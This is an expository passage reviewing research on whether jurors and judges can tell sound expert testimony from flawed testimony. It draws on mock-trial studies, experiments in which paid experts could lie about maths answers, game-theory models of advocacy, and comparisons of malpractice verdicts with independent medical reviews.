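Kovera and her colleagues have often used an invented sexual harassment case. A psychologist testifies about her own study of whether sexually suggestive material changes how men treat women at work. Such a study can go wrong in several ways:

- It may lack a control group. If every man sees the material, nobody knows how the men would have behaved without it.
- It may contain a confound, meaning that something else differs between the groups. Perhaps the men who saw the material also met a different woman.
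- It may allow experimenter bias. If the assistant who rates the men's behaviour knows who saw what, she may find what she expects.
- It may have poor construct validity, which means that it does not measure what it is supposed to measure. How close a man sits to a woman might be a poor measure of harassment.

According to Kovera's review for the Association for Psychological Science, the jurors tested by McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) failed to recognise missing control groups, confounds or the risk of experimenter bias. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) reports a slightly better result. In that experiment, 223 people eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse trial in which the defence's expert described his own study of witnesses' memory. They rated a sound study above one without a control group, but did not mark a study down for a confound or experimenter bias.

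A control group may be the concept that most people already knew. Hans cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults could explain why a study needs one. The experiment was also too small to rule out weaker effects. If its participants were divided evenly, about 56 people saw each version of the study, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

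People do notice how many participants a study had. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested about 180 members of the public and about 180 people with doctorates. Each read several short criminal cases. In one, police had questioned a drug suspect's 16-year-old son, and the suspect's lawyer cited research showing that suggestive questions can distort a witness's memory. The research had about 10 participants in some versions and about 1,000 in others.

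Members of the public rated the reliability of large studies at 68 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that of small studies at 53. In a second experiment the averages were 65 and 54. People with doctorates distinguished more sharply between them, with averages of 70 and 43 in the first experiment. They also trusted a repeat of an earlier study, or an analysis pooling several studies, more than a single new study, while members of the public did not. Neither group placed more trust in studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, a practice meant to stop researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the best result.

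None of this affected how guilty participants thought the suspects were. Those who had just rated a study as much more reliable gave the suspect roughly the same guilt rating, usually close to the middle of the scale. This is partly excusable, because the research was about memory in general, and a juror could accept all of it without knowing whether the police had misled this particular boy. Even so, a study of 1,000 people should count for a little more than a study of 10. Wiechert and colleagues warn that participants read brief summaries, heard no opposing argument and did not deliberate, so the results are weak evidence about verdicts in real trials.

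### When cross-examination helps

Cross-examination has mixed results too. Austin and Kovera (2015) found that jurors became better at recognising a missing control group when the lawyer's questions were scientifically informed. But such questions did not help jurors see that a study had poor construct validity (Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, 1999) or that a psychological test was unreliable, giving inconsistent results (Chorn and Kovera, 2019). Informed questions seem to work best when jurors already partly understand the flaw.

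In *Considering Forensic Science*, Scobie (2018), an Australian researcher working independently of Kovera's group, found that cross-examining an expert about the science did not make mock jurors think the evidence any less reliable. The jurors read an expert's evidence identifying a suspect by his fingerprints, his voice or measurements of his face in photographs, and then read a cross-examination about either the science or the expert's qualifications and experience.

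In all of these experiments, the lawyer had good questions to ask. Kovera, Russano and McAuliff (2002) tested whether lawyers would think of them. They showed attorneys the sexual harassment case with either a sound study or a flawed one. Of the attorneys, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert, and they were no keener to do so when the study was flawed. When they described how they would cross-examine the psychologist, they seldom mentioned problems with the study's design, and did so just as often when the study was sound.

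In a real trial, a lawyer's own expert can suggest better questions for cross-examining the other side's expert. A party who cannot afford an expert may go without both effective cross-examination and opposing expert testimony.

### What jurors rely on instead

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, describe earlier work by Joel Cooper and others in which mock jurors were less likely to notice flaws in the science when an expert used complicated language. The jurors paid more attention to the expert's credentials, his pay and how often he testified. Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) called the resulting distrust of well-paid, frequent witnesses the "hired gun effect".

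Distrusting hired guns is reasonable, because forensic psychologists' scores shifted towards the side that had hired them. But this distrust is less useful for choosing between two experts, since usually both are paid. A mock juror in the experiment by Salerno and colleagues told the others that pay was irrelevant because "they both got paid for it anyways". Pay and frequency of testifying are also only indirect signs of error, since either a professional witness or a newcomer may present an excellent study or a terrible one.

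Credentials are a better guide in everyday life. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, showed 498 people short biographies of invented experts on subjects such as nutrition and homelessness. Long experience of researching the subject raised trust by 0.54 standard deviations, a relevant degree by 0.53 and recognition from other experts by 0.41. A degree from a famous university added only 0.11, and a large following on social media 0.09. These priorities are sensible, but they are least useful in court, because each side's lawyer looks for an expert with an impressive record.

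Credentials mattered much less once people knew what the expert believed. In another experiment, Güngör and colleagues asked 1,776 Americans how much they trusted someone who had written a bestselling book on abortion. The writer was either an experienced researcher with medical training or a mechanical engineer with little experience. Participants trusted the qualified writer more, but sharing the writer's view on abortion had more than twice the effect. They gave an average trust score of 5.1 to an unqualified writer who agreed with them and 4.0 to a qualified one who did not. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights were equally biased.

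Few lawsuits raise anything as divisive as abortion, so this is close to the worst case. But jurors can also form a preference during the trial. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (Curley, Munro and Dror, 2022) describes two experiments by Carlson and Russo, one of them with people called for jury duty. Participants tended to favour one side before they had heard all the evidence, and then interpreted the rest in that side's favour. Jurors who hear an expert late in a trial may therefore already want to believe one expert over the other.

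An expert's understanding of the subject may matter little to jurors. *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015) varied how much a forensic expert appeared to know in a mock trial. The differences in jurors' reactions were statistically significant but too small to help much in predicting their decisions.

Jurors may also overestimate how well they understand an expert, and so have little reason to look for flaws in the testimony. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, Jones and Haga (2025) told 291 people about imaginary discoveries, such as stalactites that hum, without explaining any of them. People who read that scientists understood the discovery rated their own understanding at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for people who read that scientists did not. In a second experiment, with a mock court hearing, the same effect led participants to find the expert more credible and give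 the testimony more weight.

### Whether discussion improves the verdict

Real jurors talk before they decide, and most of the experiments leave this out. Salerno and colleagues put 192 students into 32 juries of six. Each jury had three students who had scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard and three who had scored low.

The students listened to a recorded trial in which a man blamed his colon cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. Each side's expert had given PCBs to rats. One study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review before publication. The other had none of these. Half the juries heard the plaintiff's expert present the better study, and half heard the company's expert present it. The experts had similar credentials and pay, and in every version lawyers questioned both about these and about how often they testified. Half the juries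 also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study.

The students rated how credible each expert was, on a scale from 1 to 6, before and after they deliberated.

| What the lawyers asked about | Expert with the good study, before and after | Expert with the flawed study, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, pay and past testimony | 4.6, then 4.8 | 4.9, then 4.4 |
| The same, plus the flaws in the weaker study | 4.5, then 5.1 | 4.5, then 3.5 |

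Before discussion, students who had been told about the flaws trusted the two experts almost equally. Afterwards they trusted the better expert more and the worse one less, so they had become more sensitive to quality, not more doubtful of experts in general. Their individual verdicts also improved, whether or not they enjoyed thinking hard. Discussion helped less when students had not been told about the flaws. In that group, those who disliked thinking hard became slightly less accurate, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

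Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that fitted the better study. The others agreed on the opposite verdict or reached none in the half hour they had. That is surprisingly few, since the average student leaned towards the right verdict before and after the discussion.

Of the students' remarks about the experts, 80% were about the research and only 14% about things like credentials and pay. Oddly, juries that talked relatively more about things like credentials and pay were more likely to reach the right verdict. Salerno and colleagues think that students who had already spotted the better study used these remarks to persuade those who could not follow the science. The result is only just significant (*p* = 0.048) and comes from 32 juries, so it needs replicating.

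Real jurors seem to take the science seriously too. Hans describes a study by Shari Diamond and colleagues, who recorded the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may put questions to witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions. Fewer than 6% were about credentials or experience, and a third were about the cause of the harm. During deliberations, the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. The study shows that jurors try to assess the substance of expert testimony, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed.

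### Judges do little better

American judges have to screen expert evidence before a jury hears it, so they need to recognise the same flaws. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave judges the sexual harassment case and asked whether they would admit the psychologist's testimony. The quality of her study made no difference to their decisions.

Jones and Haga give more detail about what appears to be the same experiment. Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the testimony when the study was sound. Judges with some scientific training were more favourable to the sound study, while those with none were more favourable to the flawed one. If this is the same experiment, the judges as a group were strict but did not distinguish sound science from flawed, much like the jurors who heard two experts, and the average hid the difference between trained and untrained judges.

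Chorn and Kovera (2019) tried a simpler problem, varying whether the intelligence test an expert had given a student was reliable. Judges were likely to admit the evidence either way. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* reports that, overall, judges, attorneys and jurors were largely insensitive to scientific quality.

Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed judges about the *Daubert* tests, such as a method's error rate and whether a theory is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove it wrong. Many judges accepted their role as gatekeepers, but Jones and Haga report that the vast majority did not understand the key concepts well enough to identify faulty scientific testimony.

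Judges, like jurors, tend to prefer evidence that agrees with their views. Hans describes an experiment by Redding and Reppucci (1999) in which state judges and law students read social science research relevant to the death penalty. They thought more highly of the research when its results suited their own opinion. Replacing the jury with a judge would therefore not solve the problem, though a judge has more time and must often give reasons that a higher court can check.

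### Rebuttals of forensic evidence

Other researchers have found opposing experts more effective, mainly in criminal cases where jurors trust a forensic technique too much. In two of Scobie's experiments, an opposing expert criticised the technique of identifying people by comparing facial measurements, and jurors then rated it as less reliable. Their written reasons suggested that many had learned from the criticism, although many also struggled with scientific method and expected too much of forensic science.

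Eastwood and Caldwell (2015) showed 155 mock jurors a sexual assault trial in which an expert drew invalid conclusions from a hair comparison. More jurors voted to acquit when a defence expert explained the limits of the evidence. The judge's instructions had no effect on verdicts.

The type of criticism can matter. Hans reports that Mitchell and Garrett (2021) tested several responses to a prosecution expert who had matched a fingerprint to the defendant. The defence's expert could cancel out this evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge, or that it did not belong to the defendant. Explaining the method and its substantial error rate worked less well. But in a study by Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich (2024), a defence expert's testimony about research on the limits of matching bullets to guns did weaken the prosecution's evidence.

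These results may contradict Levett and Kovera less than they seem to. In the experiments on faces and hairs, the forensic evidence was always weak, so jurors who had become suspicious of every expert would have done as well as jurors who had understood the criticism. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed to include sound forensic evidence and check that jurors still believed it. Still, when jurors are known to trust a weak technique far too much, an opposing expert is useful even if the expert only creates general doubt. The risk is that an expert who can persuade jurors to discount a bad fingerprint match may also be able to persuade them to discount a good one.

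### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Kovera or her former students helped conduct most of the experiments on flawed research, often using the same few invented cases. Participants usually read a short summary. They could not ask questions, and their answers did not affect anyone's freedom. Curley and colleagues note that researchers seldom have access to real deliberations, and that even assembling twelve people in one room for an experiment is expensive.

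The verdicts in these experiments are also hard to judge as right or wrong. A juror may see that the defence's expert relied on a bad study and still acquit because the other evidence is weak, so a verdict that stays the same when the study gets worse is not necessarily a mistake. Jurors' ratings of the research are a fairer test, but jurors missed most flaws there as well.

Greater sensitivity to flaws is harder to detect than general doubt. In the simplest experiment, jurors see a sound or flawed study, with or without an opposing expert. Researchers can test whether the expert lowered trust overall by comparing two averages. To test whether she made jurors more sensitive, they must measure how much more jurors trust the sound study than the flawed one, and compare that difference with and without the expert. This requires about four times as many participants to detect an effect of the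 same size. Levett and Kovera could therefore have found the general doubt and missed a modest gain in sensitivity. The experiments give better evidence that opposing experts make jurors more doubtful overall than that they fail to help jurors recognize flaws.

Hans is more optimistic about real juries. In a classic study, judges recorded how they would have decided cases that juries were hearing, and they agreed with the jury in 78% of both civil and criminal trials. Later researchers also found high agreement, and they found no more disagreement in complex trials than in simpler ones, although we would expect more if jurors were struggling to follow the evidence. This is only partly reassuring, because judges miss the same flaws and may agree with a jury that is wrong.

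Richard Lempert avoided that problem by examining 13 complex trials that scholars or journalists had described in detail. He considered 11 of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. In one trial, several workers had the lung disease asbestosis, and their expert testified that it gets worse over time. The jury awarded damages as though all of them would become as ill as the sickest. The disease varies from person to person, but the defence had not called anyone to say so.

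## Paid experts who know the right answer

Trials are a poor test of whether people believe the right expert, because nobody can be sure which verdict was right. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) instead asked students to solve mathematics problems after hearing from two people who had seen the answers.

The 324 participants attended a large public university. The problems came from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and each had two answers, "a" and "b". Students had 60 seconds per problem. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and gained or lost nothing for a blank. A control group worked without advice. In the other groups, the experimenter picked two students at random before each problem and showed them the correct answer. Each of these experts then told the rest "a" or "b", and either could lie.

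One expert, the aligned expert, gained 50 cents for every student's correct answer and lost 50 cents for every wrong one. For the other, the opposed expert, the gains and losses were reversed. Usually 11 students answered, so each expert could win or lose up to $5.50 on a problem. The students knew there was one expert of each kind but not which was which. They could not see or hear the experts, and a new pair took over for each problem, so no expert could build a reputation.

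Some groups heard only these bare statements. Others had a safeguard as well:

- **Penalty.** An expert who lied lost $15, $5 or $1.
- **Verification.** The experimenter replaced false statements with true ones before passing them on, either every time or only when a die landed on 1, 2 or 3. In some versions, an expert caught lying in this way also lost $1 or $2.
- **Reasons.** The experts argued in writing for up to three rounds, and the students read the transcript. In one version each turn cost the expert $1.

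The penalties stand in for perjury charges and damaged reputations, and verification stands in for cross-examination.

### Talk and checkable evidence

Economists had already worked out when a listener should believe someone with an interest in misleading her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) considered talk that the listener cannot check. Suppose an injured man has lost between nothing and $100,000 in earnings, with every amount equally likely. His accountant knows the amount and wants the jury to award $10,000 more. If the jury believed any exact figure she gave, she would overstate the loss by $10,000, so the jury can't simply believe her figures.

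The accountant can still tell the jury something. Suppose she says only whether the loss is above or below $30,000, and the jury awards the middle of the range she names, which is $65,000 for the higher range and $15,000 for the lower. If a man lost exactly $30,000, she would like him to get $40,000, which is equally far from both awards. She prefers the lower award if he lost less and the higher award if he lost more, so she never gains by lying. If she wanted $25,000 extra instead of $10,000, no dividing line would work and she could tell the jury nothing. Sobel and Crawford showed that, under certain assumptions, a listener learns more as the two sides' interests grow closer. The listener must know how partisan the speaker is and reason correctly from that.

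An expert who wants the listener to be wrong can teach her nothing by talk alone. Adding an expert who wants her to be right does not help if she cannot tell them apart. When they disagree, she has no reason to prefer either. She might decide to trust them when they agree, but then the opposed expert would always disagree. Boudreau and McCubbins therefore predicted that students who heard bare statements would do no better than students who heard nothing. They expected a $15 penalty for lying to work, because an opposed expert who lied would lose at least $9.50 overall, while one who told the truth would lose at most $5.50.

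Evidence that the listener can check is more promising. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who can hide evidence but cannot fake it. In the solvent case, nine of twelve studies found no excess of kidney disease. Suppose that both toxicologists know all twelve, and that a naive juror sides with the majority of the studies she sees. If the woman's expert shows the juror only the three that help the woman, the company's expert has reason to produce the other nine, and the juror reaches the same verdict as if she had read all twelve. The same argument applies if most of the studies favour the woman. Whenever the jury is heading for a verdict that the full evidence does not support, the side that the full evidence favours can win by disclosing everything.

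A shrewder juror might not need the second expert. If she knows that there are twelve studies and sees only three, she can assume that the other nine were unfavourable, so the woman's expert would want to produce any favourable ones. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary if the listener is well informed and sophisticated enough to draw such inferences. For other listeners, competition is not generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

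Opposing experts can share an interest. Two fingerprint examiners may disagree about a print, yet neither may want the jury to hear how often examiners make mistakes. The argument also requires both sides to have the evidence and the juror to understand it. Mock jurors often failed to understand it when looking for flaws in a study.

### How honest the experts were

Students cannot check a bare "a" or "b". Reasons are closer to checkable evidence, because a student who can follow the mathematics can test it. The table gives the changes Boudreau and McCubbins estimated, in percentage points. It compares experts' honesty with that of experts who made bare statements, and students' accuracy with that of students who had no advice.

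| Condition | Change in how often experts told the truth | Change in how often students were right |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | (baseline) | +14 (not significant) |
| $15 penalty | +44 | +56 |
| $5 penalty | +45 | +50 |
| $1 penalty | +41 | +51 |
| Certain verification | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Certain verification and $1 penalty | +46 | +58 |
| Certain verification and $2 penalty | experts always told the truth | +60 |
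| 50% chance of verification | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| 50% chance of verification and $1 penalty | +41 | +46 |
| 50% chance of verification and $2 penalty | +35 | +40 |
| Reasons, free | −11 (not significant) | +44 |
| Reasons, $1 a turn | −5 (not significant) | +43 |

The largest gain was 60 points, so students without advice must typically have been right on no more than about 40% of problems. This is worse than chance because blank answers counted as wrong. When experts gave reasons, the aligned expert always told the truth and the opposed expert always lied, so exactly half of their statements were true. If that was 5 to 11 points below the rate for statements without reasons, roughly 55% to 60% of those statements were true.

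The 14-point gain for bare statements appears to cover only the problems on which at least one expert did not tell the truth. Much of that gain may have come from students guessing instead of leaving a blank, since they earned no more on these problems than the control group. Students were 37 points more likely to be right when both experts told the truth than when they did not. Over all problems, students who heard bare statements earned about 6 cents more per problem than those without advice, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The 2008 abstract presents this as competition improving decisions, but a year later the same researchers wrote that competition alone tended not to help.

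A $1 penalty for lying worked surprisingly well. Experts who faced it were not significantly less honest than those who faced a $15 penalty, even though a lie could be worth more than $1 to them. Suppose that all 11 students are right when the experts agree, but only 60% are right when they disagree. By lying, the opposed expert can expect to turn 4.4 right answers into wrong ones. She gains 50 cents on each instead of losing 50 cents, so the lie is worth $4.40 to her before the penalty. On easy problems, experts may have thought that a lie would fool nobody. Some may also have disliked breaking a rule that carried a penalty, however small.

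Verification alone did not make experts significantly more honest, since being caught carried no penalty. When verification was certain, it still helped students, because they received only true statements, but they did not get every problem right. Some later said they had been bored, had made a mistake or had wanted to see what would happen. Boudreau and McCubbins point out that in an earlier experiment, people paid to call heads on an unseen coin toss did so only 86% of the time.

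These safeguards are hard to copy in court because they relied on an experimenter who knew the right answer, whereas judges need experts because they don't know it. Courts can punish an expert who lies about something they can check later, such as whether she ran a test, but they can seldom prove that she doesn't believe her own opinion. Cross-examination is also much weaker than the laboratory's verification, because a lawyer may cast doubt on a false statement but can't replace it with a true one before the jury hears it.

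### Trusting experts when they agree

Students who heard bare statements seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed were telling the truth. They were nearly always right, since both experts lied on only two occasions.

It is easy to work out how much this rule should help. Suppose that the aligned expert always tells the truth, the opposed expert lies with probability *q*, and a student working alone is right with probability *p*. The experts agree with probability 1 − *q*, and the student is then certain to be right. Otherwise she decides alone. Her overall chance of being right is

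(1 − *q*) + *qp*.

If *q* is 0.7 and *p* is 0.6, the student is right 72% of the time instead of 60%. The gain of 12 percentage points equals (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), the chance that the opposed expert tells the truth multiplied by the chance that the student would have been wrong without help.

The students' earnings suggest a *q* of roughly 0.7. They earned 25 cents more on problems where both experts told the truth than on the others. Averaged over all problems, this added about 7 cents, so both experts must have told the truth about 28% of the time. The estimate of how many bare statements were true suggests a lower figure, between 10% and 20%. If *q* were 0.85, the gain would be only 6 points.

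If the opposed expert always lies, *q* is 1 and bare statements add no information. She has a financial incentive to lie, because she loses money by agreeing when students trust agreement. The rule of trusting agreement therefore helps only when opposed experts fail to pursue their own interests. No participant served as an expert on more than 14 problems, and many served on far fewer, so they had little time to learn. More experienced experts would probably have lied more often.

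The formula also assumes that the opposed expert is equally likely to lie on every problem. She would do more damage by lying mostly on hard problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, and students working alone get 90% of them right, while on the other half they get only 30% right. If the opposed expert lies on 40% of the easy problems and all of the hard ones, *q* still averages 0.7 and *p* still averages 0.6. But students will get 96% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones right, or 63% overall, a gain of 3 points instead of 12.

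In a lawsuit, expert shopping pushes *q* towards 1 on the main question, because a lawyer will not knowingly call an expert who agrees with the other side. The rule may help with smaller points, such as how common kidney disease is among solvent users, but jurors must still work out what the agreed figures imply.

### Weak students and hard problems

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to examine who benefited and on which problems. They classed students as strong or weak according to whether their SAT mathematics score was above or below the group's median. They classed a problem as hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it. The table shows estimated earnings per problem, in cents. A few estimates exceed the 50-cent maximum because they are predictions from a statistical model.

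| Condition | Weak students | Strong students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Bare statements | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $15 penalty | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $5 penalty | 34 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
| $1 penalty | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Certain verification | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Certain verification and $1 penalty | 37 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Certain verification and $2 penalty | 38 | 37 | 55 | 53 |
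| 50% chance of verification | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| 50% chance of verification and $1 penalty | 20 | 16 | 35 | 43 |
| 50% chance of verification and $2 penalty | 29 | 39 | 45 | 14 |
| Reasons, free | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Reasons, $1 a turn | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

Strong students earned significantly more than weak ones when they had no advice or heard only bare statements. The difference was not significant in any other condition, and Boudreau and McCubbins concluded that the gap had closed. Their conclusion is convincing for the penalties of $15 and $5, where weak students earned as much as strong ones or within a cent of it. It is much less convincing for reasons. Strong students were still 7 cents ahead when reasons were free, the same as without advice, and 11 cents ahead when reasons cost $1 a turn. These gaps were not significant only because the estimates were less precise. Reasons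 helped weak students a great deal, but they helped strong students at least as much.

On easy problems, students who read reasons earned 41 to 45 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who heard bare statements. On hard problems they earned 12 cents, no more than with bare statements. For a student who answers every problem, 12 cents corresponds to being right 62% of the time. With the $15 penalty, students earned 40 cents on hard problems, which corresponds to 90%. They could do this without following the mathematics, as long as they realised that the penalty deterred both experts from lying.

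Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments on hard problems were too difficult for most students, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. The students also had only 60 seconds to choose an answer after receiving the transcript, whereas jurors have days, can discuss the evidence with each other, and have lawyers to explain it. But even the weak students scored as high as the 87th percentile nationally, and SAT problems are simpler than most epidemiology.

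The strangest result came from the 50% chance of verification without a penalty. Students lost 9 cents per hard problem, which is worse than leaving it blank. The die should have given them two true statements about half the time, and trusting those would have earned around 25 cents per problem. A few unlucky rolls might explain the loss. The same condition produced nearly perfect answers on easy problems, and when a $1 penalty was added, students did better on hard problems than on easy ones. The results for these weaker safeguards are too erratic to show which works best.

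### Two advocates or one investigator

Boudreau and McCubbins concluded that reformers need not replace the adversarial system with a judge-led one. But they compared opposing experts with no expert at all, not with a neutral expert appointed by the court. In their experiment, a neutral expert who had seen the answer could simply have announced it. Comparing partisan and neutral experts is only interesting when someone has to find the answer first, and several economists have studied that case in theory.

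*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argued that two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the reasoning. Suppose a court cannot prove how hard anyone worked or what they found, so it can only base rewards on its decision. If it pays a lone investigator when it changes the status quo, she will stop once she has evidence for one side, because evidence for the other side would cancel it out and cost her the reward. If it pays her when nothing changes, she can earn the money by doing nothing.

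Two advocates avoid this problem because each looks for evidence on one side only. Suppose a search costs $1,000 and has a 50% chance of finding something. An advocate wins if she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens 25% of the time, so a $4,000 reward for winning is just enough to make her search worthwhile. But if both advocates search over a long period, one who sees the other succeed early may give up. Beniers and colleagues found that having one side search first and the other respond makes it cheaper to keep both working, but the decision is slower or based on less evidence.

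The argument fits lawyers better than expert witnesses, whose fees must not depend on who wins. However, a witness who helps win a case may be hired again. The argument also depends on the assumption that the neutral investigator works only for a reward tied to the decision. Courts pay the experts they appoint for their time, so these experts have no financial reason to stop after finding evidence for one side or to search especially hard.

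Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Even if an arbitrator who investigates the case is on average as well informed as the two parties, he does better by letting them argue it, because he can choose which of them has to prove its case. Suppose a solvent is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. The maker has an 80% chance of holding decisive proof if it is harmless, and the woman has a 20% chance if it is harmful. Neither can fake proof. If the maker loses whenever neither side produces proof, the decision will be wrong only when the solvent is harmless and the maker cannot prove it, which happens 10% of the time. A neutral investigator who has a 50% chance of finding the proof, and otherwise tosses a coin, will be wrong 25% of the time.

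But the burden of proof must fall on the right side. If the woman loses whenever nobody produces proof, the decision will be wrong 40% of the time, which is worse than the neutral investigator's record. American civil courts normally do put the burden on the person suing.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither system is always better. In their model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence from each side, while a neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. The parties know more, but the investigator is impartial. Comparing extremes can work well if both sides search equally hard, because their exaggerations cancel out. If one side consults ten experts and the other can afford only two, the midpoint between their best opinions will be about half a standard deviation too favourable to the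 richer side. On the Psychopathy Checklist, where honest scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the error is about 1.5 points.

### Experts who are wrong or sincere

The experts in the laboratory had seen the correct answer, so the opposed expert always knew when she was lying. In a real dispute, both experts may sincerely believe they are right. A penalty for lying would do little to change the opinion of a toxicologist who thinks a harmless solvent is dangerous. It would also have done little to stop the forensic psychologists' scores from shifting towards the side that hired them, since the psychologists probably believed the scores they gave.

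Experts' mistakes also weaken the rule of trusting agreement. Suppose that both experts share the same mistaken belief with probability *e*. If the opposed expert reports her belief honestly, the two will then agree on a wrong answer. If she lies, they will disagree as before and the student will decide alone. Her chance of being right becomes

(1 − *e*)(1 − *q*) + *qp*.

With *q* at 0.7, *p* at 0.6 and *e* at 0.2, this is 66%, so experts who are wrong 20% of the time halve the rule's benefit. If they are wrong 40% of the time, the benefit is zero, because they are then no more reliable than the student.

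Experts' mistakes do less harm when they are independent. If two experts are each wrong 20% of the time for unrelated reasons and both report honestly, an answer they agree on will be right 94% of the time. But experts in the same field have often read the same textbooks and learned the same methods, so they may well make the same mistakes.

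## Malpractice verdicts compared with independent medical reviews

Researchers can't know for certain whether the verdict in a real trial was correct, but in medical malpractice cases they can ask a doctor with no stake in the outcome to review the medical records afterwards. To win, an injured patient normally has to prove that the treatment fell below the standard other doctors would have met, and that this caused the injury. Jurors need medical experts for both points, so doctors testify on opposing sides in almost every malpractice trial. If juries tend to believe the better expert, patients should win more often when the independent reviewer thinks the care was bad.

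Philip Peters, a law professor at the University of Missouri, reviewed the research in *Doctors & Juries* (2007). He drew on seven studies from 1989 to 2006, according to Live Science's *Juries Overwhelmingly Side With Doctors in Malpractice Cases*. The table compares how often patients won at trial with how often they received a settlement. The trial figures are Peters's, as reported in ABA Journal's *Med-Mal Rx*, and he covered settlements in *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements* (2007). Insurers and lawyers negotiate settlements, so only the last column shows what jurors decided.

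| Reviewers' opinion of the evidence of negligence | Claims that ended in a settlement payment | Jury trials that the patient won |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Unclear | 40–65% | 20–30% |
| Strong | 85–90% | 50% |

Patients with better evidence do better at trial, so jurors are not choosing between the experts at random. But when juries disagree with the reviewers, they mostly side with the doctor. Doctors win nearly all the trials that reviewers think they should win, and about half of those that reviewers think they should lose. The quality of care mattered less in one study cited in Day on Torts' *Surprise! Juries Favor Doctors*, where patients won 21% of the cases that reviewers called defensible, 30% of the unclear ones and 42% of the indefensible ones.

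Many doctors fear that a plausible hired expert can win money for a patient who received good care. In a passage quoted in KevinMD's *An against-the-grain study suggesting that health courts actually would be tougher* (2007), Peters replies that the battle of experts is "more likely to shelter negligent physicians".

### What 1,452 claim files showed

The most recent study that Peters reviewed, *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), examined a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers, most of them closed between 1995 and 2004. A doctor from the relevant specialty read the insurer's file and the medical records for each claim, which took 1.6 hours on average, and rated from 1 to 6 how strongly the evidence suggested that a medical error had caused the injury. The researchers counted a rating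 of 4 or more, meaning "more likely than not", as an error.

In 73% of the claims the outcome matched the review, meaning that the patient received money if the reviewer had found an error and nothing otherwise. Most mismatches went against the patient: in 16% of claims the reviewer found an error but the patient got nothing, while in about 10% the patient received money although the reviewer found no error. The share of claims paid rose steadily with the reviewer's confidence that an error had occurred, from 19% at the lowest rating to 84% at the highest.

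These figures mix settlements with verdicts, and only 15% of the claims went to a verdict. The two look quite different when separated.

| | Reviewer found an error | Reviewer found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a verdict: patient received money | 77% (614 of 798) | 34% (134 of 398) |
| Decided at trial: patient won | 43% (39 of 91) | 9% (11 of 117) |

The verdict agreed with the reviewer in 145 of these 208 trials, or 70%. If every jury had simply found for the doctor, 56% would have agreed. Of the 63 verdicts that went against the review, 52 favoured the doctor. Out of court the mismatches were more evenly split, with 184 errors that brought no payment and 134 payments without an error. (Elsewhere in the paper, Studdert and colleagues count 45 wins for patients at trial, where these figures add up to 50. The difference is too small to change the pattern.)

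### How far to trust the reviewers

When a verdict and a review differ, the reviewer may be the one who is wrong, since doctors who review the same case often disagree. In Studdert's study, a second doctor reviewed 148 of the files without knowing the first rating. Their agreement on whether there had been an error had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 for surgery and 0.42 for missed or late diagnoses. Between verdicts and reviews in the 208 trials, kappa is about 0.35, although cases that reach trial are probably harder to judge than the rest.

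Other comparisons of doctors' judgments also found substantial disagreement. In *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio, Weaver and colleagues, 1996), pairs of doctors searched New York hospital records for injuries caused by treatment. The pairs disagreed completely about 971 of 7,533 records, and agreed that there was such an injury in only 757. Peters puts the normal rate of disagreement between experts, in medicine and elsewhere, at 25% to 30%. He argues that nobody should expect courts to agree with reviewers much more often than reviewers agree with each other.

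To see whether the reviewers' mistakes could explain the whole pattern, suppose each reviewer is wrong in one case out of five, whether or not the care involved a real error. Two such reviewers making independent mistakes would disagree 32% of the time, slightly more than Peters's figure. If 40 of every 100 cases that reach trial involve a real error, a reviewer would flag 32 of those 40 and, mistakenly, 12 of the other 60. The total of 44 matches the percentage of trials that reviewers flagged in Studdert's sample.

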